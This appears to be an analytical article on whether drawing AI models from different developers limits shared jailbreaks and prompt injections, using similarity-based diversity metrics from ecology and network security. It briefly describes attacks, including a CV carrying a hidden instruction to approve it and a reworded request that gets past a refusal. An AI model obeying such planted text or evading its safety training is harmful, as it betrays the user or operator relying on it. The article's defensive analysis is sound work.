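# Does using foundation models from different developers limit shared jailbreaks and prompt injections? Measuring diversity by similarity

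## Shared failure, jailbreaks and prompt injections

A common-mode failure occurs when one cause makes several systems fail. Engineers worry about these failures because they defeat backups, as when a flood stops both a generator and its spare. An organisation that runs several AI models has the same problem when a single attack works on all of them. The attack is usually text, which is easy to copy and send again.

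One precaution is to use models from different developers in the hope that they do not share weaknesses. People who defend computer networks have long relied on a similar hope, and some have tried to measure this diversity. They score the similarity of each pair of products from 0 (wholly different) to 1 (identical), then use the scores to compute an effective number, which is roughly how many distinct products the network contains when near-duplicates count only partially. Whether this method suits AI models depends on how the models are built and how attacks on them work.

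### Foundation models and what rests on them

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a report by Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models, introduced the term "foundation model" for any model trained on broad data that people can adapt to many tasks. The large language models behind chatbots are the best-known kind.

In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe the stages of building a foundation model. The developer first collects and filters an enormous body of text and other material. In pretraining, a neural network then learns the patterns in that material, for text by predicting what comes next. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting base model has wide knowledge but no particular training in what to refuse.

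After pretraining, developers fine-tune the model, which means training it further on smaller and more carefully chosen data. Some fine-tuning prepares the model for a job, such as reading radiological images, and some is safety training, which teaches it to decline harmful requests. A common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge the model's outputs and the training process rewards the kinds they prefer and penalises the rest. Because safety training comes after pretraining, the abilities it is meant to restrain may still be present in the model. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a guide to attack terminology for the US standards agency NIST, notes that attackers try to recover those abilities.

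A model is also only one part of a product. Bengio and colleagues give the example of GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, which is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and content processing. The company that sells a system may not have trained the model inside it. In *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, Neumann and Singh describe a customer-service chatbot that runs one organisation's model on another's machines, while a third company adds safety filters and its own reference material. Each party usually sees only the components it manages. A firm that buys chatbots from three vendors could therefore be using the same model in all three without knowing it.

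Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, which developers recover by having many customers use the same model. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022), a study of what happens when many decision-makers share data or models, considers the extreme case, in which a whole field builds nearly everything on one or a few foundation models. A flaw that persists in the adapted versions could then cause failures across the field. The 2021 Stanford report makes the stronger claim that all the adapted models inherit the original's defects. That is probably too strong for attacks, because later fine-tuning and added filters can fix some vulnerabilities. Vassilev and colleagues claim more cautiously that a foundation model's vulnerabilities can potentially reach many applications, while each application may add its own.

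### Who attacks whom

A jailbreak is a user input that makes a model produce output its safety training should prevent. Suppose a developer has trained a model to refuse to write fake customer reviews. A user asks for one, gets a refusal, rewords the request and gets the review. The user is the attacker, and the attack breaks rules set by the developer or by the company running the product.

In a prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in material that the model will read, such as a web page or a file, and these make the model act against its user or operator. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs against a list of requirements. One candidate hides an instruction in their CV for the model to approve it, and the recruiter gets a worthless recommendation.

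The programmer Willison (2024) complained that people keep saying "prompt injection" when they mean jailbreaking. Vassilev and colleagues distinguish direct prompt injection, in which the user's own text overrides the application designer's instructions, from indirect prompt injection, in which the text comes from a third party. Here, "prompt injection" without an adjective means the indirect kind.

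The distinction matters for shared failure because the two attacks exploit different things. Prompt injection works because a language model receives its instructions and the material it reads as one stream of text and predicts what comes next. A database with properly written queries keeps the two apart and never treats a customer's entry as a command. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, doubts that anyone will ever fix the problem as completely in language models. If he is right, every developer's models have this weakness, and choosing a different supplier won't remove it. The same planted text won't necessarily work on all of them, though. Developers train models to give real instructions priority over text that merely looks like instructions, and one developer's training may stop an attack that gets past another's.

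Jailbreaks exploit gaps in safety training. Each developer does its own safety training, which gives some reason to expect the gaps to differ, but developers may use similar data and methods, which could easily leave similar gaps. Knowing how jailbreaks and prompt injections work is not enough to tell whether the same attack will succeed on models from different developers, so researchers have to measure how often it does.

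### Measuring joint failure

The two main measures are the attack success rate, which is the share of attack attempts that succeed against one model, and the transfer rate from model A to model B, which is the share of attacks successful on A that also succeed on B. To illustrate how they relate with invented numbers, suppose a tester tries the same 200 attacks on both models.

| | B fails | B holds | Total |
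|---|---|---|---|
| A fails | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| A holds | 10 | 140 | 150 |
| Total | 40 | 160 | 200 |

The attack success rate is 25% for A (50 of 200) and 20% for B (40 of 200). Of the 50 attacks that broke A, 30 also broke B, so the transfer rate from A to B is 60%. The transfer rate from B to A is 75% (30 of 40). The two rates differ because B is harder to break, so the 30 shared attacks are a larger share of the attacks that broke it.

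The chance that one attack breaks both models follows from an identity that holds for any two events:

P(A and B fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails given A failed)

In this example, the joint failure rate is 0.25 × 0.60 = 0.15, which matches the 30 attacks out of 200 in the table. If the failures were independent, A's failure would not change B's chance of failing. The second factor would then be B's ordinary failure rate, 0.20, and the joint failure rate would be 0.05. An organisation that assumed independence here would underestimate its joint risk by a factor of three.

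The transfer rate estimates the second factor, but only for the attacks the tester used. It is easy to misread in two ways.

A low transfer rate from A to B may just mean that B resists nearly all attacks, whatever their source. In that case, a more robust model from A's developer might have done equally well. Attributing the low rate to the change of developer requires comparing it with B's own attack success rate, and ideally with the transfer rate to a second model from A's developer that is about as hard to break as B.

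A transfer rate above B's ordinary failure rate does not prove that the models share a flaw, either. Suppose half the attacks in a collection are crude and never work, and the other half are skilled and work on each model 40% of the time, independently of whether they work on the other. Each model then has an attack success rate of 20%. But any attack that broke A must have been skilled, so it has a 40% chance of breaking B, double the ordinary rate, entirely because of the mix of attacks. Any realistic test probably has some dependence of this kind, which is another reason to compare pairs of models on the same attacks instead of interpreting a single transfer rate alone.

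### The monoculture argument

The case for mixing suppliers is older than foundation models. Its best-known statement in computing is *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003), a report by seven security specialists on the dominance of Microsoft Windows. One market researcher put Windows at 94% of the consumer client software sold in the United States in 2002. The report's publisher, a trade association, had already campaigned against software monopolies, but it maintained that the specialists had reached their conclusions independently.

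Geer and colleagues argue that Nimda and Slammer, worms that copied themselves from machine to machine, spread so fast because nearly every computer had the same vulnerabilities, so their makers had to guess very little about the next target. Redundancy, meaning more copies of the same thing, protects well against random faults but does little against a cascading failure, because the same worm can infect any extra computers with the same vulnerability. To survive cascading failures, they argue, an organisation needs more than one kind of computer and more than one brand of operating system, as a farmer plants more than one crop to guard against blight. They proposed that no operating system should exceed 50% of the installed base in a critical industry or in government.

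With redundant copies of one product, the second factor in the identity stays close to 1 for an attack that can reach every copy. Adding a product from a second vendor is meant to lower it, on the assumption that different vendors' products have mostly different flaws. The paper states this assumption as a principle and doesn't measure it. It was reasonable for operating systems, because competing companies had written much of the code separately. But Nimda, one of the paper's own examples, suggests a limit. It could spread through any of five separate vulnerabilities, and an attacker who can combine exploits for five holes in one product can presumably combine exploits for holes in two products. Someone attacking several AI models could do the same, so the benefit of using models from different developers depends a good deal on what counts as one attack.

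The report also mixes two complaints about Windows, that it was everywhere and that it was badly made. It estimated from the size and complexity of Microsoft's code that the company's products would have 15 to 35 times as many flaws as other operating systems. If so, replacing half the Windows machines with other systems would have helped even if variety itself had no benefit.

The later record is mixed. Engineers first proposed diverse software for safety, to keep a system running when one version of a program failed. *Measuring Software Diversity, with Applications to Security* (2013) reports that experiments did not find the hoped-for difference in failures, although they did find improvements. It also cites two studies that found statistically significant security benefits from very diverse environments. Three years after the 2003 report, Geer felt vindicated when Microsoft announced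 that Windows Vista would scramble parts of its code to resist viruses and worms, according to eWeek's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006). Vista's scrambling shows that software can be diversified within a single vendor's product.

With foundation models, the worry is instead that models with different names may be much alike. *Scaling Sameness*, from the Australian research group Gradient Institute, says that models trained on similar data with similar techniques can form a monoculture even when they come from different providers. It cites a study of more than 350 language models in which two models gave the same answer about 60% of the time when both got a benchmark question wrong. Agreement was strongest among the largest and most accurate models. This gives reason to suspect that models share vulnerabilities, but little more, because the study did not test attacks.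 The figure also counts only questions that both models had already failed, so it is not the second factor in the identity. Some agreement would also arise by chance where a question offers only a few wrong answers.

### The question

When an attack from a given set succeeds against model A, is it less likely to also succeed against model B if B comes from a different developer than if B is a comparable model from A's developer? Can a similarity score, computed before anyone attacks B, predict how much less likely?

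The two parts of the question could have different answers. Changing developer might help on average even if no available score identifies the pairs for which it helps. Or a score might predict transfer well, and knowing the developer might add nothing further. Whether a score can predict transfer matters in practice because attack testing goes out of date. A test measures a model's vulnerability at one moment, as Vassilev and colleagues point out, and new attacks or further training can change the result. With a score that worked, an organisation could compare candidates before testing every pair and decide which pairs to test first.

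Even a low second factor protects only against a single attack breaking every system, not against an attacker breaking any one of them. The first harm matters to a company that needs at least one working assistant at all times, or that has one model check another's output and is safe as long as the checker resists the attack. The second matters if, for example, three assistants can each read the same customer records. An attacker then needs to break only the weakest, and adding a model from a new developer gives them another system to attack. *Quantifying Cybersecurity Effectiveness of Software Diversity* (Chen, Garcia-Lebron and colleagues, 2021) reports a related problem in simulated attacks on computer networks. Diversity did not necessarily make the whole network more secure, because much depended on how vulnerable the alternative software was.

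## Scoring diversity as an effective number of products

A similarity score compares only two products, so an organisation that runs several needs a way to combine the scores. In *Network Diversity* (2016), Zhang, Wang and colleagues developed one for computer networks to rate their resistance to zero-day attacks, which exploit flaws that defenders do not yet know about. Since unknown flaws can't be counted, they measured how varied a network's products were. The simplest of their three metrics, d1, is adapted from ecologists' measures of species diversity and needs only each product's share and its similarity to the others. The other two are based on an attacker's route from machine to machine.

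### From counting to effective numbers

Zhang and colleagues point out that measuring variety by the number of different products, which ecologists would call richness, ignores how many copies of each product there are. A network with two copies of product A and two of product B has a richness of 2, and so does a network with one copy of A and three of B, although the second is closer to a monoculture.

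To take account of this, d1 starts from each product's share, p_i, which is the number of instances of product i divided by the number of instances of all products. The shares go into a formula called Shannon entropy:

H = −Σ p_i ln p_i

Entropy measures how uncertain someone would be about which product a randomly chosen instance runs. It is 0 if every instance runs the same product and ln n if n products have equal shares.

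Entropy is awkward to interpret as an amount of diversity. Doubling the number of equally common products from four to eight raises it by only half, from 1.39 to 2.08. The ecologist Jost argues in *Entropy and diversity* (2006) that entropies are not diversities and that researchers should convert them to effective numbers. For Shannon entropy, the effective number is r = exp(H), which undoes the logarithm and gives 4 and 8 in these two cases. In the small networks above, r is 2 for the even split and 1.75 for the uneven one.

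The last step is to divide by the total number of instances, t:

d1 = r / t

d1 is 1 if every instance runs a wholly different product and 1/t if they all run the same one. Dividing by t makes d1 hard to compare between organisations of different sizes. For example, if one company spreads four AI assistants evenly over four unrelated models and another spreads a hundred over the same four, their d1 values are 1 and 0.04. Yet in both companies, an attack that works on one model puts a quarter of the assistants at risk. For a model pool, r is usually more useful.

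### Adding similarity

The calculation so far treats any two products as completely different, however similar they are. Leinster and Cobbold objected to the same assumption in ecology in *Measuring diversity* (2012). Under the usual measures, six species of barnacle counted as no less diverse than six dramatically different species. Zhang and colleagues used Leinster and Cobbold's solution.

It requires a table, Z, of similarity scores. The entry Z_ij is the score for products i and j, and every product scores 1 with itself. The next step is to calculate, for each product,

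(Zp)_i = Σ_j Z_ij p_j

This is the average similarity between product i and an instance picked at random, and Leinster and Cobbold describe it as the product's "ordinariness" (they were writing about species). A product is ordinary if it is common or if it resembles products that are common. Putting ordinariness in place of the plain share inside the logarithm gives the similarity-sensitive effective number:

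r = exp(−Σ p_i ln (Zp)_i)

Suppose an organisation divides its work equally among four models, and every pair has a similarity of 0.3. Each model's ordinariness is 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.3 = 0.475. When all the products are equally ordinary, r is 1 divided by their ordinariness. Here r is 1 / 0.475 ≈ 2.11, so the four models count as slightly more than two.

If one model does 70% of the work and the other three do 10% each, the main model's ordinariness is 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.79, and each of the others has an ordinariness of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.37. The formula then gives 1.59. The table shows r for both ways of dividing the work, again with invented similarities.

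| Shares of the four models | All distinct | Every similarity 0.3 | Every similarity 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 4.00 | 2.11 | 1.29 |
| 70%, 10%, 10%, 10% | 2.56 | 1.59 | 1.17 |

If Z_ij is the transfer rate from model i to model j, the ordinariness of model i, (Zp)_i, is the share of the organisation's work that an attack successful on that model can be expected to reach. In the uneven example, a successful attack on the main model would reach 79% of the work on average, and one on a minor model would reach 37%. The effective number is the reciprocal of a weighted geometric mean of these shares.

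The formula still works when transfer rates differ by direction, because Leinster and Cobbold do not require Z to be symmetric. For the earlier pair of models, with transfer rates of 60% one way and 75% the other, equal shares give an effective number of 1.20.

Ordinariness can be averaged in different ways. Leinster and Cobbold define a family of effective numbers with a parameter, q, that controls how much weight common products get, and d1 fixes q at 1. When q is infinite, only the most ordinary product matters, and the uneven example scores 1/0.79 = 1.27 instead of 1.59. The lower figure is probably more useful to an organisation that mainly fears an attack on its busiest model. Leinster and Cobbold recommend plotting the result for every q, because the ranking of two communities can change with q.

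Adding a product can lower the score. *Maximizing diversity in biology and beyond* (Leinster and Meckes, 2015) gives the example of a forest with one species of oak and ten of pine, all equally abundant. An eleventh pine species increases the proportion of pine, so it is reasonable for diversity to fall. Similarly, two unrelated models with equal shares of the work have an effective number of 2. If the organisation adds a near-copy of one of them, with a similarity of 0.9, and gives each model a third of the work, the number drops to 1.96. If it instead gives the unrelated model 49% of the work and splits the rest between the near-copies, the number rises to 2.05.

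### The ceiling on adding developers

The case of equal shares and equal similarities has a simple formula. With n products, each has a share of 1/n. If every pair has similarity s, each product's ordinariness comes from its own share plus s times everyone else's:

(Zp)_i = 1/n + s(n − 1)/n = (1 + (n − 1)s)/n

All the values are the same, so the effective number is the reciprocal:

r = n/(1 + (n − 1)s)

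As the number of developers n grows, the effective number r approaches 1/s, where s is the similarity between models from different developers. If s is 0.3, r stays below about 3.33 however many developers are used.

| Number of equal products | Similarity 0.1 | Similarity 0.3 | Similarity 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.82 | 1.54 | 1.18 |
| 4 | 3.08 | 2.11 | 1.29 |
| 10 | 5.26 | 2.70 | 1.37 |
| 100 | 9.17 | 3.26 | 1.42 |
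| Ceiling | 10.00 | 3.33 | 1.43 |

The effective number stays below the ceiling of 1/s for any shares, because a product's ordinariness is s + (1 − s)p_i, which is always more than s. An organisation with four models at similarity 0.3 would gain more by replacing them with four at 0.1 than by adding six more at 0.3.

Statisticians use the same formula to discount measurements that are correlated with one another. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) apply it to AI models that judge other models' answers, replacing s with the correlation between the judges' errors. They find that ten judges provide about as much information as 3.5 independent ones, but warn that this doesn't mean 3.5 judges could replace the ten. Similarly, an effective number of 2.11 doesn't mean that an organisation could drop two of its four models without losing anything.

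The ceiling is specific to the formula for r. *The Vendi Score* (Friedman and Dieng, 2022) proposes a different effective number, calculated from the eigenvalues of the similarity table, which roughly show how many independent ways the items vary. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (2026), a survey of diversity measures for datasets, lists the Vendi Score among several that researchers can read as effective numbers. Like r, the Vendi Score is n for n wholly distinct items and 1 for identical ones, but between those extremes the two can differ widely. At similarity 0.3, the Vendi Score is 3.56 for four items, 7.7 for ten and about 45 for a hundred, and it keeps rising without limit as items are added.

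Friedman and Dieng criticise the Leinster–Cobbold measure because it ignores correlations between features. Items can differ in shape, colour or both, for example, and a collection is more varied if those differences do not always go together. That is a good reason to prefer the Vendi Score for a dataset, but for attacks the better choice depends on what the organisation wants to know. If 30% of the attacks that break one model also break any given other model, a successful attack will on average reach at least 30% of the work, however many models there are. The ceiling on the Leinster–Cobbold measure reflects this limit. A hundred such models would have a Vendi Score of 45, which is a badly misleading guide to how well they contain an attack.

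But the ceiling applies to the average reach of an attack, not to the chance that every model fails together. An organisation that needs only one assistant to keep working could still benefit from a fifth or sixth developer after r has almost stopped rising.

### Four versions of Chrome

Zhang and colleagues applied the similarity-sensitive version of d1 to Google's Chrome browser. In January 2015, Chrome had two branches in development, 41 and 42. The researchers compared a version from each, published nine minutes apart, and found that 9,338 of roughly 75,000 source files differed. They defined file similarity as the fraction of files that were unchanged, which came to 0.875. The same measure for lines of code was 0.937. Versions from the same branch were almost identical, and two from branch 42 differed in only three files.

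They then considered a network running four versions, one from branch 42 and three from branch 41. If all four count as one product, d1 is 0.25, the lowest possible value for four instances. Including the file similarities raises d1 to 0.262 and the effective number of products from 1 to about 1.05. If all four versions come from branch 41, d1 stays very close to 0.25.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that similarity between versions may have a meaningful impact on diversity. The change is about 5% of the original figure, which is a weak basis for a defence. No other split between the two branches would have done much better, because two products at similarity 0.875 have an effective number of at most 1.07. Ignoring similarity would have changed the result much more. Treating each version number as a separate product would have given the network a score of d1 = 1, with four effective products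 instead of 1.05. An organisation buying AI would make a similar mistake if it counted several versions of one developer's model as separate models.

### Is source code the right thing to compare?

The result also depends on Zhang and colleagues' choice to compare files. Comparing lines instead would have given an effective number of about 1.02, roughly halving the gain, and neither figure is based on actual flaws.

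File similarity would approximate the transfer rate if flaws were spread evenly through Chrome's files, because a flaw in one version would have about an 87.5% chance of being in a file that the other version shares. But a flaw can depend on a few lines. If the three files that changed between the two versions from branch 42 contained a repair to a serious hole, an attack through that hole would work on the older version and fail on the newer one, although their file similarity is 0.9999. Conversely, two companies can write browsers separately, with hardly a line in common, and both end up vulnerable because they follow the same badly designed standard.

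In a close parallel from biology, Leinster and Cobbold consider someone studying how differently strains of the malaria parasite appear to the immune system. Any two strains look nearly identical across the whole genome. The relevant differences are only in the part that determines the parasite's antigens, the molecules the immune system recognises. Leinster and Cobbold conclude that there is no single correct way to fill in the similarity matrix Z, because the right values depend on which characteristics matter to the user.

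To assess the risk of shared attacks, a similarity measure should reflect whether the same attack works on both products. Source code is at best an indirect guide to this, and it is less useful for foundation models than for browsers because two models can run on nearly the same code but behave very differently if their developers trained them on different data. Records of past vulnerabilities allow a more direct comparison of ordinary software, but foundation models need their own measures. The formula works with any of these measures, but its result is only as relevant to security as the similarities used to calculate it.

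### What an effective number leaves out

Even with ideal similarity scores, r does not measure how well each product resists attacks. Suppose an organisation runs three copies of a model that 1% of attacks break. Its effective number is 1, and 1% of attacks break all three copies. It then switches to three models that count as wholly distinct. Each is broken by 30% of attacks, and their failures are independent. The effective number rises to 3, but 2.7% of attacks (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3) now break all three models, and 66% break at least one. The organisation is worse off on both measures, even though its score is the highest possible for three models. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem when they limit d1 to cases where all the products can be treated equally.

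If transfer rates were used as similarities, a low score could mean that the models are alike or just that they are easy to break. For example, four models that each fall to 30% of attacks, independently of one another, would have transfer rates of 0.3 and an effective number of 2.11, even though they share no weakness beyond what chance would produce.

The metric also does not account for connections between products. Zhang and colleagues describe three web servers running the same software and reading files from a shared storage machine. Replacing the software on two of them would raise d1, but a worm that can infect only the third could still reach the other two through the shared files. AI assistants could face a similar risk. If one assistant writes to a document that others read, an attacker who controls that assistant may be able to influence the others without compromising each one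 directly.

How much the connections matter depends on how exposed the products are. Zhang and colleagues simulated worms spreading through networks, running each set-up 500 times. When attackers could reach half of the possible points of attack from the start, the benefit of diversity was almost proportional to d1. When they could reach only a tenth, the share of machines that escaped infection followed a metric based on attack routes more closely than d1. This fits an earlier version of the work by Wang, Zhang and colleagues, *Modeling Network Diversity for Evaluating the Robustness of Networks against Zero-Day Attacks* (2014), which recommends d1 for judging how widely malicious software might spread. The simulation is weak evidence that diversity works in practice, because each worm could exploit only one to three randomly chosen product types, which assumes that different products have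 different flaws.

For common-mode failure, the effective number's most serious omission is the worst single attack. Each entry in Z describes a pair of products, and pairwise values do not determine how often a whole group fails together. In an invented example, two pools of four models are tested against the same 1,000 attacks. In both pools, every model falls to 300 attacks, every transfer rate is 30%, and the effective number at equal shares is 2.11.

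| Attacks that break | Pool 1 | Pool 2 |
|---|---|---|
| All four models | 8 | 90 |
| Two or three models | 340 | 0 |
| Exactly one model | 412 | 840 |
| No model | 240 | 70 |

In the first pool, the models fail independently. In the second, 90 attacks work on every model, and each model has another 210 attacks that work on it alone. An attacker who picks an attack at random is about eleven times as likely to disable the whole second pool as the whole first pool, and no calculation from the pairwise scores could distinguish the two.

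*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves the same point for wrong answers. For three or more models, the pairwise correlations between their errors cannot determine how often all of them are wrong. The paper also measures the gap on 67 models from 21 providers. All the models failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%), while a standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted about 2.1%. The observed figure rests on few problems, and some faulty answer keys could have contributed to it. Pairwise scores could be even more misleading about deliberate attacks than about ordinary mistakes, because an attacker has more reason than an exam-setter to look for an input that defeats every model.

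## Estimating similarity from shared vulnerabilities and tracing attacks through a network

One attack can break two products if both have the flaw it exploits, so counting the flaws two products have shared tests their similarity more directly than comparing their source code. Li, Feng and Hankin (2018) used this method in *Improving ICS Cyber Resilience through Optimal Diversification of Network Resources* to plan defences for industrial control systems (ICS), the computers that run power plants, pipelines and factories. They then used the similarity scores to estimate how easily an attack would spread from machine to machine.

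### Similarity as shared flaws

Li and colleagues took their data from the US National Vulnerability Database, which lists publicly reported flaws and the products each one affects. They scored every pair of products by Jaccard similarity, which is the number of flaws the two share divided by the number found in either:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

For example, Windows 7 had 1,028 recorded flaws and Windows 10 had 453, with 164 on both lists. Together the lists contain 1,028 + 453 − 164 = 1,317 different flaws, so the score is 164 / 1,317 = 0.124. The table gives some of their results for flaws reported between 1999 and 2016.

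| Pair | Shared flaws | Jaccard similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Windows 8.1 and Windows 10 | 421 | 0.697 |
| Firefox and SeaMonkey | 683 | 0.450 |
| Internet Explorer 8 and 10 | 240 | 0.386 |
| Ubuntu 14.04 and Debian 8 | 195 | 0.208 |
| Windows 7 and Windows 10 | 164 | 0.124 |
| Windows 7 and Mac OS X 10.5 | 109 | 0.081 |
| Chrome and Firefox | 15 | 0.005 |
| Windows 10 and Ubuntu 14.04 | 0 | 0 |

Li and colleagues observe that products from the same vendor tend to be more similar, and that similarity scores fall as the gap between release dates grows. Shared code would explain both patterns, since a company reuses its own code and gradually replaces it. It also explains most of the exceptions. Separate teams develop SeaMonkey and Firefox, but both build on code from the Mozilla project. Ubuntu's developers start from Debian. Both pairs score higher than Windows 7 and Windows 10, even though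 those two come from one company.

The 109 flaws shared by Windows 7 and Mac OS X are harder to explain this way. Some may belong to applications that run on both systems.

Li and colleagues also give a real example of separately written browsers sharing a flaw through a common standard. The 2016 flaw lies in how HTTP/2, a protocol for loading web pages, interacts with the lower-level protocol that carries its data. The database lists Internet Explorer, Edge, Chrome, Safari, Firefox and Opera as affected.

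### What the database misses

Low scores are less trustworthy than high ones, because a shared flaw counts only if someone has recorded it against both products. Windows XP and Windows 10 have a score of 0, but Microsoft had ended support for XP before it released Windows 10, so researchers had little reason to check whether new flaws also affected the old system. Garcia, Bessani and colleagues (2013) warn in *Analysis of operating system diversity for intrusion tolerance* that the database sometimes fails to list obsolete versions that are vulnerable. The database also lists only six flaws shared by Opera and Chrome up to 2016, which is suspicious because Opera's developers switched to the code behind Chrome in 2013.

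The database can also list the same flaw twice under different identifiers, so matching identifiers would miss the overlap. In *On the Effectiveness of Software Diversity*, Han, Gao and Deng found such a case in two programs for handling disc images, MagicISO and UltraISO, which both failed when a certain type of file contained an overlong filename. To find matches like this, they had to compare the wording of the descriptions by computer and then check the results by hand.

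### Why Jaccard similarity is not a transfer rate

The chance that a randomly chosen Windows 7 flaw is also in Windows 10 is 0.16 (164 / 1,028), and the chance that a randomly chosen Windows 10 flaw is also in Windows 7 is 0.36 (164 / 453). These rates correspond to the transfer rates defined earlier if every flaw is equally likely to be attacked and any attack on a shared flaw works on both systems. The Jaccard score of 0.124 is lower than both rates.

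It can never be higher than either rate, because it divides the same number of shared flaws by the combined list, which is at least as long as each product's own list. If T(A→B) is the share of A's flaws that B also has, the three numbers are related by

1/J = 1/T(A→B) + 1/T(B→A) − 1

The score is most misleading when one product's flaws are nearly a subset of another's. Li and colleagues list fewer flaws for SeaMonkey than it shares with Firefox, which must be a misprint, but the pair's score of 0.450 implies that SeaMonkey has about 700. If so, Firefox has about 98% of SeaMonkey's flaws, while SeaMonkey has only 45% of Firefox's. An organisation that runs SeaMonkey and adds Firefox as a backup would gain almost no protection against attacks on SeaMonkey, but the score does not show this.

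Using the wrong rate also inflates the effective number. For equal shares of Windows 7 and Windows 10, the Jaccard score gives 1.78 effective products, while the two conditional rates give 1.59.

Li and colleagues nevertheless use the Jaccard score as the probability that an exploit for one product will infect a machine running the other. Their introductory example is a network of eight machines running two products with a similarity of 0.5. They put the attacker's chance of reaching the target machine at about 0.125, which is the product of three independent 50% chances. But the chances are not independent, because a reliable exploit that works on both products will work on every machine in the network. If the attacker has a 50% chance of having such an exploit, the chance of reaching the target is also 50%.

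Treating every shared flaw as a shared attack creates an error in the opposite direction. Among the application flaws published in 2007, Han and colleagues found 29 that affected competing products, such as two web servers. They could obtain attack code for every affected product in 20 of these cases, and the code was the same across products in 14 of those 20. When a single application ran on several operating systems, the versions shared a flaw more than 80% of the time, but the attack code usually differed. The Jaccard score may therefore underestimate shared flaws and overestimate shared attacks, and there is no reason to expect these errors to cancel out.

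### Overlap among eleven operating systems

Garcia and colleagues studied whether using different operating systems could protect a service that runs as several copies. Such a service can keep working correctly as long as an attacker controls less than a certain share of the copies, usually a third, so a service with four copies can tolerate one compromised copy. But if all four run the same operating system, a single exploit can compromise all of them.

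The researchers collected 2,563 flaws that the National Vulnerability Database had recorded for 11 server operating systems between 1994 and 2011. They read the descriptions, discarded vague, disputed or duplicate entries, and sorted the remaining 2,270 by the part of the system affected.

Systems with a common origin shared far more flaws than unrelated ones. Windows Server 2003 and 2008 shared 282 flaws, or 84% of those recorded for the 2008 version. Debian and Red Hat, both versions of Linux, shared 66, or 31% of Debian's. Solaris and Windows 2000 shared 10, Debian and Windows Server 2003 shared one, and NetBSD and Ubuntu shared none.

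Much of the overlap came from applications and from flaws exploitable only with local access. Garcia and colleagues repeated the count for servers with no extra applications and no remote logins, including only flaws reachable over the network. This removed 76% of the shared flaws on average. Of the rest, 130 affected two systems, 43 affected three, and only seven affected four or more.

The most widely shared flaw affected three versions of Windows and three systems from the BSD family, which otherwise had very little in common with Windows. The flaw was in how they handled TCP, the protocol that manages most internet connections, and it let an attacker disrupt a machine's service. Another flaw affected three Linux systems and two versions of Windows through how they handled DNS, the internet's address directory. An organisation could buy from several vendors and still not notice that their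 products shared a component of this sort.

Garcia and colleagues also tested whether past overlap could predict future overlap. Using only data from 2000 to 2009, they looked for the four systems with the fewest shared flaws and chose OpenBSD, Solaris, Debian and Windows Server 2003. In 2010 and 2011, this group had two shared flaws. Over the same two years, Windows Server 2003 and 2008 shared 229, or 83% of the total for the 2003 version. A buyer using the earlier records would clearly have avoided the worst combination. The records were probably less useful for choosing among the better ones, because most pairs of systems shared no flaws in those two years. Replacing Solaris with Red Hat would have left the group with no shared flaws.

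These results are field data, but they count flaws rather than successful attacks. Garcia and colleagues point out that the database does not show whether anyone can exploit a flaw, or whether the person who reported it checked every system listed. Researchers also examine popular software more closely. The authors therefore call their results prima facie evidence that diversity is useful, and say they cannot be sure whether the estimates are too optimistic or too cautious.

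Estimates of overlap also depend on which records are used. Garcia and colleagues cite Rajnovic's analysis of 2,356 security notices from the US government's computer emergency team, which found that 21% affected more than one vendor. The figure is not directly comparable because that analysis covered all kinds of software and a much smaller database, but it is a reason not to assume that overlap between vendors is always close to zero.

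### The least effort an attack needs

In a network, an attacker often has to break into one machine to reach another, so where different products are placed can matter as much as how different they are. Because the metric d1 doesn't account for placement, Zhang and colleagues proposed two others based on the routes an attacker could take to a particular target.

Their metric d2 is based on the least effort an attacker needs:

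d2 = (fewest different products on any route) / (fewest steps on any route)

The two minimums can come from different routes. Zhang and colleagues count distinct products because an attacker who has exploited a product can reuse the same tools on another machine that runs it.

In their worked example, an outside attacker wants to control a machine that runs both a web service and a remote-shell service, which lets users run commands from elsewhere. To reach it, the attacker must first break into a web server and then a machine with a remote-login service. All the web services run the same software.

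| Route to the target | Steps | Different products |
|---|---|---|
| Web server 1, login service, remote shell | 3 | 3 |
| Web server 1, login service, web service | 3 | 2 |
| Web server 1, web server 2, login service, remote shell | 4 | 3 |
| Web server 1, web server 2, login service, web service | 4 | 2 |
| Firewall, web server 2, login service, remote shell | 4 | 4 |
| Firewall, web server 2, login service, web service | 4 | 3 |

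The fewest different products on any route is two, and the fewest steps is three, so d2 is 2/3. An attacker needs only two different exploits, although a network with this layout could require three.

The table also shows where adding one new product to the network would help. If the defenders install different web software on the target machine, every route involves at least three products and d2 rises to 1. If they change the software on web server 2 instead, the attacker can still use the second route, and d2 stays at 2/3.

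The weakness of d2 is that it depends only on the minimums, so it may not change when an attacker gains another route to the target.

### The average effort, and when diversity backfires

The metric d3 combines all the routes. It compares the attacker's chance of reaching the target in the actual network, p, with the lowest chance that would be possible if products that now appear in several places were replaced by distinct ones, p′:

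d3 = p′ / p

A value of 1 means that making more of the products distinct would not reduce the risk. A low value means that sharing products has made the network much easier to attack than it needs to be.

To calculate the probabilities, Zhang and colleagues assume that an attacker has a 0.08 chance of being able to exploit any given product, and that an attacker who can exploit a product that runs in several places has a 0.9 chance of succeeding at each one. They apply these figures to two simple designs, one where the attacker must break two components to reach the target and one where breaking either component is enough.

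| What the attacker must break | Both run the same product | They run different products |
|---|---|---|
| Both components | 0.08 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.0648 | 0.08 × 0.08 = 0.0064 |
| Either component | 0.08 × (1 − 0.1 × 0.1) = 0.0792 | 1 − 0.92 × 0.92 = 0.1536 |

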